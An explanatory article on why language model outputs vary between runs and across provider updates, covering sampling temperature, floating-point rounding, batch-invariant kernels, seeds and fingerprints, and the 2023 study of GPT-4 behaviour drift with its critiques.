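# Repeatability and reliability of language model outputs when models are updated or use live data

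## What does it mean for a model's output to be repeatable?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models on their own servers, and the public uses them through chatbots, search pages and other companies' software. A model's output is repeatable to the extent that sending the same request to the same system under the same conditions produces the same result. Spreadsheets do this reliably, but language models often don't. This matters most when people rely on an answer after first reading it, as when a researcher publishes data that a model produced or a bank has to explain a decision to its regulator.

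### From scores to words

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's *Glossary* puts the average Claude token at about 3.5 English characters. A model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. The model uses them to score every token that could follow the text so far. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

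Chance enters at the draw, by design, and a setting called temperature controls how much of it there is. The software divides each score *z* by the temperature *T* before it applies softmax, so that token *i* gets the probability

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

If a model completing the sentence "The company plans to" gives "raise" a score of 2 and "keep" a score of 1, and no other token has a chance, it picks "raise" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.2 it picks "raise" 99% of the time, and at 1.4 only 67%. The scores are divided by the temperature, which is impossible at 0, so the software takes the top-scoring token instead. A University of New Mexico teaching page calls this greedy decoding. It involves no random choice, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs at temperature 0. Rounding differences on the servers are one reason.

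Small differences then spread because each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next. If two runs that have matched so far have a 99% chance of matching on the next token, the chance that they match for 300 tokens (a few paragraphs) is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Several other components usually sit between a model's weights and the reader. Developers reach a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The product's harness, meaning the software around the model, supplies context, tools and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the user's message. The harness may also perform retrieval, which means fetching documents at the time of the request and giving them to the model.

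### Five terms that determine an output

All of this fits in one line:

*y* = *f*(*x*, *w*, *c*, *e*, *u*)

The output *y* depends on the request *x*, the weights *w*, the configuration *c*, the retrieved evidence *e*, and the sampling and numerical noise *u*. If all five stay fixed, the output is always the same. If only *u* varies, the same request can produce a range of outputs. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) likewise treats a language model as a probability distribution over outputs for a given version, prompt and settings.

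| Term | What it contains | Who controls it | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*, request | The user's words and attachments | The user | Only when the user changes it |
| *w*, weights | The numbers that training has set | The provider, or whoever runs a downloaded model | At a new release |
| *c*, configuration | System prompt, harness, temperature, safety filters, routing of requests | The application's developer and the provider, each for a part | On any day, sometimes without notice |
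| *e*, evidence | Web pages, files, database entries | Their publishers, and the search system that selects them | Continuously on the live web |
| *u*, noise | Random draws and rounding | Developers in part, through temperature and similar settings; otherwise the provider's machines | At every request |

A developer who wants to keep *w* fixed has to know whether the application calls a snapshot or an alias. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, and its identifier is meant never to point to anything else. An alias is a name that the provider can redirect to newer versions. Their names can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes claude-sonnet-4-6 as a snapshot and claude-sonnet-4-5 as an alias for the latest dated version of that model.

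Pinning a snapshot fixes a model's weights but not the system that serves it. Anthropic acknowledges that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed model can change, occasionally with small visible effects. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that setting the temperature to 0 can reduce sampling variation within one snapshot but doesn't guarantee that the provider will still be serving that snapshot next month.

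### Stable, correct and checkable

A repeatability test holds *x*, *w*, *c* and *e* in the formula fixed and measures how much *y* changes. Measurement science has long applied the same idea to instruments. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines a *repeatability condition of measurement* as requiring the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location, over a short period of time. Reproducibility is the ability of someone else, or the same person later, to obtain the same result from the recorded method and materials. JCGM's corresponding definition allows different locations, operators and measuring systems, and its notes call for stating which conditions changed and which did not.

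Researchers define the terms for repeatability differently. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) records that ACM, the main computing society, swapped its definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" to match other fields. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, reserve "reproducibility" for the same model applied to new data. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a study of health questions about H5N1 bird flu, uses the word to mean consistency when the question is reworded. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5 scored 0.962 on that measure and 0.932 when the researchers repeated identical prompts. It is odd to find more agreement across different wordings than across copies of one wording, and a reader who took "reproducibility" in its usual sense would miss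 this.

Reliability is broader than repeatability and means how consistently a system gives acceptable answers across runs, wordings and time. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) separate reliability from average accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a study of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. For one of their measures, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average the results over all tasks. Two agents that both succeed half the time can therefore get different scores. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0. Users can learn to work around the first agent's failures, but they have to check everything the second one does.

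The same arithmetic gives a perfect score to an agent that fails every task every time. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera write, "Stability, however, is not accuracy," and a model that gives last year's tax threshold on every run is repeatable and wrong. Variation can also be harmless. Someone who asks twice for ways to cut a heating bill may get insulation the first time and a heat pump the second, and both are sound advice. Repeatability also depends heavily on the kind of question. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports a test in which a DeepSeek model answered 44 questions about one paper eight times. Text similarity between runs averaged 0.664. It reached 0.921 for factual items such as the publication reference, while explanatory answers varied more, though a similarity score cannot show whether any of those explanations was wrong.

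An answer is verifiable if people can test its claims against evidence. It is auditable if they can reconstruct afterwards which model, settings and evidence produced it. An answer can have one property without the other. An answer with an accurate citation may be easy to verify even if nobody knows which model wrote it, and a company may have a complete log of how its system made a prediction that no one can yet check.

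### How much sameness is enough?

"The same result" can mean identical text, the same decision, the same distribution of answers or the same error rate. The text can change while the decision stays the same. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, asked commercial models whether public documents on blood glucose meters met given requirements, and sent each of 70 prompts five times a day on two days. On the first day, the full text from Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through Anthropic's own API, differed between runs on all 70 prompts. The label (satisfied, not satisfied or cannot determine) differed on 11 prompts, and the passages cited as evidence differed on 23, so on at least 12 prompts the model gave the same label but cited different evidence. On one prompt, the five runs returned "satisfied" once, "not satisfied" once and "cannot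 determine" three times.

Under the third standard, researchers compare the spread of many answers instead of matching single ones. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose it for social science. Researchers run the task repeatedly, and a replication succeeds if its results fall within preset margins, such as two standard deviations from the original mean. They want the margins to cover disagreement on individual items as well as overall scores, because the fourth standard can be met even when many individual answers change. Suppose a classifier sorts the same 1,000 patients into urgent and not urgent in March and again in June, and makes 50 mistakes each time. The error rate is 5% both times, but if the mistakes fall on different people, 100 patients have received a different answer.

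Identical text guarantees the same decision, and an unchanged distribution of answers to the same questions guarantees the same expected error rate. Neither guarantee runs backwards. The right choice depends on the use:

- **A debugging session** needs identical text. An engineer who changes one line and sees a different output has to know that the line was responsible, and ordinary variation would hide that.
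- **A medical triage tool**, which ranks patients by urgency, needs the same decision for the same patient, in whatever words. Its error rate has to stay low too, but that cannot stand in for consistency in the single case. Suzuki makes the parallel argument for device paperwork: statistical agreement suffices for questions about populations, whereas each recorded judgment is an individual decision.
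- **A creative assistant** needs at most a steady distribution, so that the range and quality of its suggestions hold up. Identical text would be a defect. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar allowance when they let users leave consistency of working method out of the score for open-ended creative work.

In triage, disagreement between runs can be a useful sign that a case is borderline, and forcing one fixed answer would hide it. A sensible design might run each case several times and refer the patient to a nurse whenever the runs disagree. The decision whether to refer should then stay the same when the whole process is repeated.

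Whichever standard applies, a few identical runs are only weak evidence that an output is repeatable. Suzuki calculates that after five identical runs, the chance of a different output on each run could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

### One question, asked in March and in June

Suppose an investor asks an assistant in March, "What is this company's current dividend policy?" The assistant says that the company pays 50 cents a share each quarter and intends to raise the payment every year. In June the investor asks the same question, and the assistant says that the company pays 50 cents and promises no increases. The request *x* is the same both times, so any of the other four terms could have caused the difference.

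If the assistant calls the model through an alias, the provider may have replaced the weights behind it between the two dates. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new snapshots for the alias chat-latest on 5 May, 28 May and 24 June. The newer model may have been given the same annual report but not classified "intends" as a commitment. Detecting this requires the snapshot identifier for each answer or, if that is unavailable, the alias, the date and the provider's list of changes.

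The configuration *c* may instead have changed while the weights stayed the same. For example, the assistant's developer might have added a line to the system prompt in April that forbids statements about future payments. The provider can also make changes. On 13 March OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-5.4 handled images without changing the model's name, so an investor who attached a photograph of a dividend notice might have got a different reading before and after the fix. Dated copies of the system prompt, the settings and the harness version would show what the developer changed, but outsiders depend largely on the provider's announcements to learn what the provider changed.

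When a question asks about something "current", a change in the answer most likely comes from a change in the retrieved evidence. The company may have dropped its promise in May, and the June search found the announcement. In that case, the June answer is correct, and repeating the March answer would have been an error. Or the company may have changed nothing, and the search system happened to rank a careless news article first in June. Distinguishing the two cases requires the saved text of the pages as the model received them, with their addresses and retrieval times.

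It is also possible that nothing changed. If 70% of runs mention annual increases, two single runs will disagree on that point 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), whether they are minutes or months apart. To detect this, someone has to run the question several times on each date and keep the two batches separate. If the system did change, pooling them would produce an average that describes neither the March system nor the June one. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* raises this danger for any sampling over a long period.

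With those records, an investigator can change one factor at a time. The investigator first gives the June system the pages saved in March and runs the question ten times. If the annual increases reappear in about seven of the ten answers, the evidence was probably responsible. If they do not, the investigator keeps the March pages, restores the March system prompt, and then calls the March snapshot if the provider still serves it.

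The terms are not fully independent, though. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026) models a search-backed answer as a chain in which the system decides whether to search, retrieves pages, ranks them and then writes, with a separate source of randomness at each step. A new snapshot may compose a different search query and retrieve different pages. In the log, a change in *w* then looks like a change in *e* unless the query is also recorded.

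For studies that classify a fixed set of texts, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera ask researchers to report the exact model version, the prompt, the temperature and other sampling settings, the software and the date of access. For the dividend question, researchers would also need to record the system prompt, the search query and the retrieved pages. Even careful records may not make an output exactly repeatable when someone else runs the model. *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (2026), a study of AI-written changes to software, recorded model identifiers, prompts, settings and the source files supplied to the models, but still could not guarantee exact reproduction, partly because a hosted model can change while its identifier stays the same.

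## Why does an unchanged model give different answers to the same prompt?

Identical prompts often produce different texts even at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a test of this. The lab's researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, at temperature 0. They got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, as far as the date of Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

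The request, the weights and the settings were the same every time. The difference came from rounding.

### Addition that depends on order

Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the total, and neither total is exact.

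Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps eight binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next BF16 number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just over half the gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Starting from 1 and adding the small numbers one at a time leaves the total at 1, because each is less than half the gap. In FP32, a 32-bit format with 24 binary digits, both orders give the same result.

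### From a busy server to a different sentence

Rounding explains why the order of addition matters, but not why the order changes from one request to the next. Parallel computing is normally not the cause, although it is a common explanation. Most models run on GPUs (graphics processing units), which have many cores working at once, and the order would be unpredictable if each core added its result to the total as soon as it finished. But the calculations that produce a token normally contain no such step. When Thinking Machines Lab ran one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same bits every time.

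The other traffic on the server varies from one run to the next. Servers process requests in batches because a GPU that handles one request at a time wastes most of its capacity, and the batch size changes with demand. The small GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, divide up the work according to the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers on two cores. When the request is alone, the kernel gives each core half of the sum and computes (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). When four requests arrive together, there is enough work to give each core whole requests, and the kernel computes *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* from left to right. The rounding therefore happens at different points in the sum, even though the user's numbers are the same.

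A server can be deterministic, meaning that the same set of requests always gives the same set of answers, and still look random to each customer, who has no control over what other customers ask. But some systems vary even when the set of requests is the same. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, found that the default attention kernel from Nvidia's cuDNN library gave varying results on an H100 GPU when a prompt was the only one in the batch. In one set-up, four runs of the same prompt on Qwen3-8B gave two different texts, and the variation disappeared when the researchers switched that kernel off.

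Tiny rounding differences usually don't change which token scores highest, but they can when two tokens are almost tied. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. In one of the runs by Qi and colleagues, a token's score at the 280th position fell by one such step, from 24.625 to 24.5, which was enough for another token to score highest. Under softmax at a temperature of 1, a lead of 0.125 means odds of *e*^0.125, or about 1.13 to 1, so a single step can turn an even split between two tokens into a split of about 53 to 47. Yuan and colleagues give an example with a shift of about this size. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, a ratio of 1.13. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

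Once two runs differ by a token, they are continuing different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) had the model Llama-3.1-8B answer requests one at a time and then again on a loaded server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference. After it, most pairs of answers had almost no further matching stretch. One inserted word can produce that result by shifting every later token one place, so the texts may be closer in meaning than the count of matching tokens suggests.

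Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, load alone changed the text on 790 problems but the final answer on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the counts were 484 and 16. Accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% for the first model and between 94.6% and 94.9% for the second. A researcher who needs only an average score could ignore these differences, but they matter more when software acts on each answer. Qi and colleagues found that 2 of 188 requests to use an external tool produced a different command when the arrangement of the batch changed.

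### Long reasoning makes it worse

Reasoning models write long working notes before they answer, so rounding has more chances to change a token. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (NeurIPS), Yuan and colleagues tested two reasoning models and two ordinary ones at temperature 0. They ran each model on 12 set-ups: two types of GPU (Nvidia's A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated the tests in three number formats, including FP16, a 16-bit format that keeps three more binary digits than BF16. The table gives the standard deviations across the 12 set-ups on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

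| Model | Accuracy, in percentage points (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) | Answer length, in tokens (BF16 / FP16 / FP32) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 9,190 / 5,990 / 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 9,349 / 7,822 / 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 211 / 48 / 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 | 119 / 50 / 0 |

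The study's headline standard deviation of 9 points needs care because the test had only 30 problems. Each problem is worth 3.3 points, so the deviation amounts to fewer than three problems. On MATH500, a larger test, the same model's accuracy varied by only 1.04 points. The swings in length are harder to dismiss because they still averaged 2,774 tokens on MATH500, and they matter to researchers who claim to have made reasoning shorter. Part of the contrast with ordinary models comes from the study's design, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

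The researchers also tried to separate the causes. The probability of the top token varied slightly more on A100s than on L40S cards, and slightly more in small batches than in large ones. Using four GPUs instead of two increased the variation on L40S cards but not consistently on A100s. None of these factors clearly affected accuracy, so a laboratory can't avoid the problem by choosing a particular card. This makes sense if a flip depends on whether a rounding error happens to occur when two tokens are nearly tied.

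More precise arithmetic helps. On AIME'24, the first reasoning model's answers split after an average of 46 tokens in BF16 and 430 in FP16, and never split in FP32. On MATH500, more than 90% of its answers split in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32 according to the paper's main text, or 5.8% according to an appendix. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers split. The arithmetic still runs in FP32, so the saving is mainly in memory.

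Another option is to average out the variation over many runs. When the researchers sampled the first reasoning model 64 times per AIME problem at a temperature of 0.7, its mean accuracy in BF16 varied by under 0.4 points across six set-ups, slightly less than in FP32. They advise running a test many times and reporting the mean with error bars, or using FP32 if only one run at temperature 0 is feasible. They tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, so the size of the effect in much larger ones is uncertain.

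### Keeping every sum in the same order

LayerCast makes rounding errors too small to matter in most cases. Batch invariance instead leaves the errors in place but makes them identical every time. A calculation is batch-invariant if a request's numerical result does not depend on which other requests the server processes with it. Thinking Machines Lab identified three operations that needed new kernels to make them batch-invariant.

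Normalisation rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires adding up their squares. When the batch is small, a standard kernel splits each list among several cores, which changes the order of the sums. The batch-invariant kernel always gives a whole list to one core, which keeps the order of the sums fixed but leaves some cores idle when the batch is small.

In matrix multiplication, every output is a long sum of products. As the batch grows, standard libraries change how they divide these sums and even which hardware instructions they use. The lab used one configuration for every batch size, which made multiplication about 20% slower than with Nvidia's standard library. Gond and colleagues later measured a much larger gap for matrices from Llama-3.1-8B. The lab's kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second and the standard one at 527, partly because the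 lab's kernel did not use newer features of the chip.

Attention is the step in which a model combines information from earlier tokens, so its sums run across the whole text so far. Processing a long text on a single core would slow the server badly, so the kernel has to split the text into pieces. A standard kernel might split 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250 in one batch and two of 500 in another. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead of their number, so it always splits 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. It also has to treat stored and new tokens as one sequence. With blocks of 32, for example, 80 stored tokens and 48 new ones take up five blocks if handled separately, but only four if handled together.

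With all three changes, the 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but generating text took longer. On a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the lab's server took 42 seconds to write 1,000 short texts, compared with 26 seconds normally. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% after the group built the same idea into SGLang, a free program for serving models. On servers with four H100 GPUs, Xin and colleagues found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, raised the delay per token to 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal level, although the worst cases came from overloaded servers with growing queues.

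Repeatability for one user can also slow down responses for others who didn't ask for it. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, which produced 931 tokens a second in its normal mode. When one of the 11 needed a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to 415 tokens a second.

### Cheaper methods in 2026

An alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate text quickly with ordinary kernels and check it afterwards. For each request that needs repeatability, it replays a block of recent tokens in a batch of fixed shape. If the two versions differ, it discards everything after the last matching token and continues from the checked version. Users see only checked tokens. In the test with 11 requests, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, nearly the normal speed. The method suits a server on which few customers want exact repeats, because the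 extra computation grows with the number who do.

*CoRun* and *BlockLock* keep the ordinary kernels and control the shape of the batch. In *CoRun*, Zhao and colleagues have the server read each prompt on its own, then fill the batch with dummy entries up to a constant 256 places while it writes the answers. They report 15% to 324% more output than vLLM's batch-invariant mode. On a quiet server most places hold dummy entries, and with one active request the method was slower than vLLM's mode once the padding exceeded 64 places. In *BlockLock*, Qi and colleagues give a protected request a row of fixed width in a batch of fixed size. This added less than 1% to the delay of ordinary batching in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, but the guarantee of repeatable output holds only while the batch size stays the same.

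Xin and colleagues observe that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Much of the variation arises because the serving program switches kernels as the batch changes. Their method, Detent, finds the few values that trigger a switch and fixes them in advance. This made every request on the server repeatable, with delays 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal level. However, the best values depend on the traffic. In the worst mismatch, a server reading long documents was 4.17 times slower with values chosen for short chats than with values suited to long documents.

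At least one large developer, the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses batch-invariant kernels for both training and serving. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that they add negligible overhead when generating text. With overhead this low, speed is becoming a weaker reason for providers not to offer repeatable answers, at least as an option.

### What operators can switch on now

People who run a downloaded model can already use free software to get exactly the same answer each time they repeat a prompt. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta mode for this that the operator turns on with a single setting. The mode works on AMD Instinct GPUs, Intel GPUs and Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards. The developers have verified it on models including DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. It does not yet cover layers of certain unusual sizes when a model is split across several GPUs.

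SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a deterministic mode that supports Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei chips. When LMSYS introduced it, 50 trials of one prompt gave up to 18 distinct outputs in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The mode also makes answers repeatable at temperatures above 0 by tying the random draws to a number called a seed. However, Xin and colleagues found that these seeded outputs changed in all 20 tests in which another request in the batch used temperature 0 or top-p, a setting that limits the draw to the most likely tokens. The outputs stayed the same when every request used plain sampling.

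These modes make a result repeatable only on the same set-up. Zhao and colleagues exclude changes in GPU type, kernel version, number format and number of GPUs from their guarantee, since each can alter the arithmetic. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* addresses changes in the number of GPUs. An operator who wants the same text next year still has to keep the same type of hardware, the same software and the same weights.

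### Seeds and fingerprints

Customers of a hosted model can't turn on a batch-invariant mode themselves, but some providers let them set a seed, the starting number for a random number generator. The same seed produces the same series of draws, so in principle a request at a temperature of 1 can return the same text twice.

A seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities used with them. In the near-tie between "know" and "have", if "know" occupies the range from 0 up to its probability and "have" comes next, a draw of 0.48 selects "know" when its probability is 49.75% but "have" when rounding has lowered that probability to 46.64%. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a paper on randomness in AI agents, also distinguishes between seeds, which address sampling, and batch-invariant serving, which addresses the underlying numbers.

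Model providers make only limited promises about repeatability. OpenAI's *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter* promises only a "best effort" to repeat an answer. OpenAI also returns a system fingerprint, a code for the configuration of the servers that produced the answer, which may change a few times a year. If the seed, settings and fingerprint all match, outputs will "mostly" be identical. Microsoft's *Reproducible output* says that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that it tends to grow with the length of the answer. Cohere, another provider, warns that updates to a model may invalidate a seed.

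A changed fingerprint is therefore a warning that results may differ, but two answers with the same fingerprint may still come from different calculations, because the fingerprint contains no information about the batch in which each request was processed. OpenAI may also be phasing out seeds. Posts on its user forum describe the seed as deprecated (*Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*) and as available only through the older Chat Completions interface (*Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*). OpenAI's *Create chat completion* recommends a different interface for new projects.

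### Is a fixed answer a better answer?

Some researchers think deterministic inference is the wrong goal. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against it at length and treats variation as a valuable property of language models. Several parts of the objection are plainly right.

A model that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. In the mathematics test by Xin and colleagues, SGLang's deterministic mode produced the same text under every load, so Qwen3-30B-A3B got the same 84 problems wrong every time. Its accuracy was no better than in normal mode. The repeated answer can also depend on the software, because the deterministic modes of SGLang and Detent use different kernels. The same model can therefore always give one answer in SGLang and a different one in Detent.

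A fixed answer can also hide a nearly even split, as in the triage example. If a model assigns a 51% probability to approving a loan, it may still approve it ten times out of ten on a deterministic server at temperature 0. The answer is also guaranteed to repeat only for that exact prompt. Adding a comma shifts the scores slightly and may reverse the decision.

The operator can reveal the hidden split without giving up determinism by running the case with 20 different seeds. This shows the spread of answers, and anyone with the same set-up can repeat all 20 runs exactly. Repeatable arithmetic doesn't fix wrong answers or sensitivity to wording, which need separate tests. It can make those tests cleaner, though, because server load can't then cause a difference between the answers to two wordings.

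Some work, such as debugging and training, requires an exact rerun. In reinforcement learning, a server runs the model to generate answers, a program scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights using the probability that the model gave to each token. If the trainer's arithmetic differs from the server's, the trainer calculates slightly different probabilities from those used to generate the answers. Xin and colleagues found that an ordinary trainer reproduced between 1.0% and 47.7% of these values exactly. In one of their runs with mismatched arithmetic, a small model's average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 within about 200 steps, while the run with matching arithmetic stayed stable and reached 0.843.

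That run followed a recipe already known to collapse, so it does not show how often training fails for this reason. Thinking Machines Lab prevented a similar collapse either by matching the arithmetic or by adding a statistical correction for the mismatch, so exact arithmetic isn't the only cure. The widely used training library verl offers a fully deterministic mode. Its *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* puts the typical loss of speed at 10–30% and recommends the mode only for debugging, regression testing and research.

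Audits have the clearest need for deterministic output. If an auditor reruns a logged request on a deterministic system with the same set-up and gets different text, something in the log must be wrong or missing. On an ordinary server, the mismatch could also come from an undisclosed change or a difference in server load. An auditor who lacks the original set-up can still compare the numbers within a tolerance for rounding, but this shows only that the recorded answer is plausible, and when two tokens were nearly tied, the model could have chosen either.

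## How much does behaviour change when a provider ships an update?

Rounding makes an unchanged model vary from run to run, but an update that replaces the weights can change how the model behaves on every run. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known attempt to measure this effect in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, and of GPT-3.5, an older model. OpenAI was serving both snapshots, so the researchers could compare them directly. However, a developer who used an alias could have moved from the March version to the June one without changing any code.

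### Five hundred prime numbers

In the original version of the paper, the researchers asked each model 500 questions such as whether 17077 is a prime number, and told it to think step by step. GPT-4 answered 97.6% correctly in March and 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Many readers took the GPT-4 figures as proof that the model had got worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% on such a test, and one that always answers "not prime" scores 0%, regardless of their skill at arithmetic. They therefore tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, each the product of two primes. They excluded numbers with a factor below 30, so that the last digit alone could not show that a number was composite. The March version of GPT-4 classified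 almost all of these numbers as prime, and the June version classified almost all of them as composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that the update had reversed GPT-4's usual answer, and that all four model versions were about equally bad at the task.

In a revised version of the paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composite numbers, drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. With these included, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4's June score fits the critics' account, because that version called about 99% of the numbers composite and half of them were. The March score doesn't seem to fit, since a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored 50%.

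The choice of composites probably explains most of the discrepancy. About 67% of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are divisible by 2 or 5, which is clear from the last digit. A model that labelled only those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84% on the revised test, almost exactly the March score. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed these easy cases. The measured drop therefore depends heavily on the test items. It was 95 points with no composites, 33 points with random ones, and close to zero with hard ones.

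### Did the model lose an ability or change a habit?

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities, meaning what it can do, from its behaviour, meaning what it does when given a particular prompt. A model acquires its capabilities in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage of training. Fine-tuning, a cheaper stage that companies repeat regularly, affects which capabilities appear in its answers. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore expect an update to leave capabilities largely unchanged but possibly change behaviour a great deal. This reasoning applies to updates that repeat only the fine-tuning, because a successor with its own pre-training can also gain or lose capabilities.

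In the 2023 study's code test, the newer version of GPT-4 was better at writing programs but worse at returning them in the requested form. Chen and colleagues gave each model 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and asked for code only. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran correctly as submitted fell from 52% in March to 10% in June. The June version had started to add formatting marks around its code, which display it neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. When the researchers removed the extra text, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%.

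Narayanan and Kapoor had already identified the formatting marks as the problem. Chen and colleagues had submitted every answer to LeetCode's automatic judge and counted only those that passed the site's tests, so Narayanan and Kapoor were mistaken when they also objected that the researchers had checked only whether the code would run, and not whether it was correct.

The evidence is less clear on whether GPT-4 kept its ability to identify prime numbers. The June version mostly skipped the reasoning that the prompt asked for, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Telling the model to think step by step raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%, but the June version's only from 51.0% to 51.1%. To show that the ability survived, someone would have to find a prompt that restores the reasoning and check whether accuracy recovers.

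The two teams also disagree about how capable the March version was to begin with. Narayanan and Kapoor found that it typically listed the possible divisors and then gave an answer without dividing by any of them, though they concede that the line between checking and pretending to check is unclear. Chen and colleagues read the reasoning for eight numbers, judged most of it sound, and found the right conclusion in seven cases.

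An engineer can often correct a changed habit with a new prompt or a small piece of software, but a lost ability requires a different model. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that users whose prompts have stopped working will find "little comfort" in knowing that the ability still exists somewhere in the model.

Several of the other large changes that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-4 also involved its habits of answering:

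| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 | Likely reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles answered correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% | The June version gave answers without reasoning |
| Questions answered correctly by an agent that searches Wikipedia | 1.2% | 37.8% | The March version's replies did not always fit the format that the agent's software required |
| Medical licensing questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% | Unclear |
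| Opinion-poll questions answered at all | 97.6% | 22.1% | The June version more often declined to give opinions |
| Sensitive questions answered directly | 21.0% | 5.0% | Probably stronger safety measures |
| Yes-or-no answers given in the requested brackets | 99.5% | 0.5% | The June version capitalised the first letter |

A person would treat "[yes]" and "[Yes]" as the same answer, but a program that searches for the exact characters "[yes]" would have worked almost every time in March and almost never in June. Such changes can also help, as the Wikipedia agent shows. In one case, the March version found the correct answer, but the agent's software could not read the reply and returned an error message.

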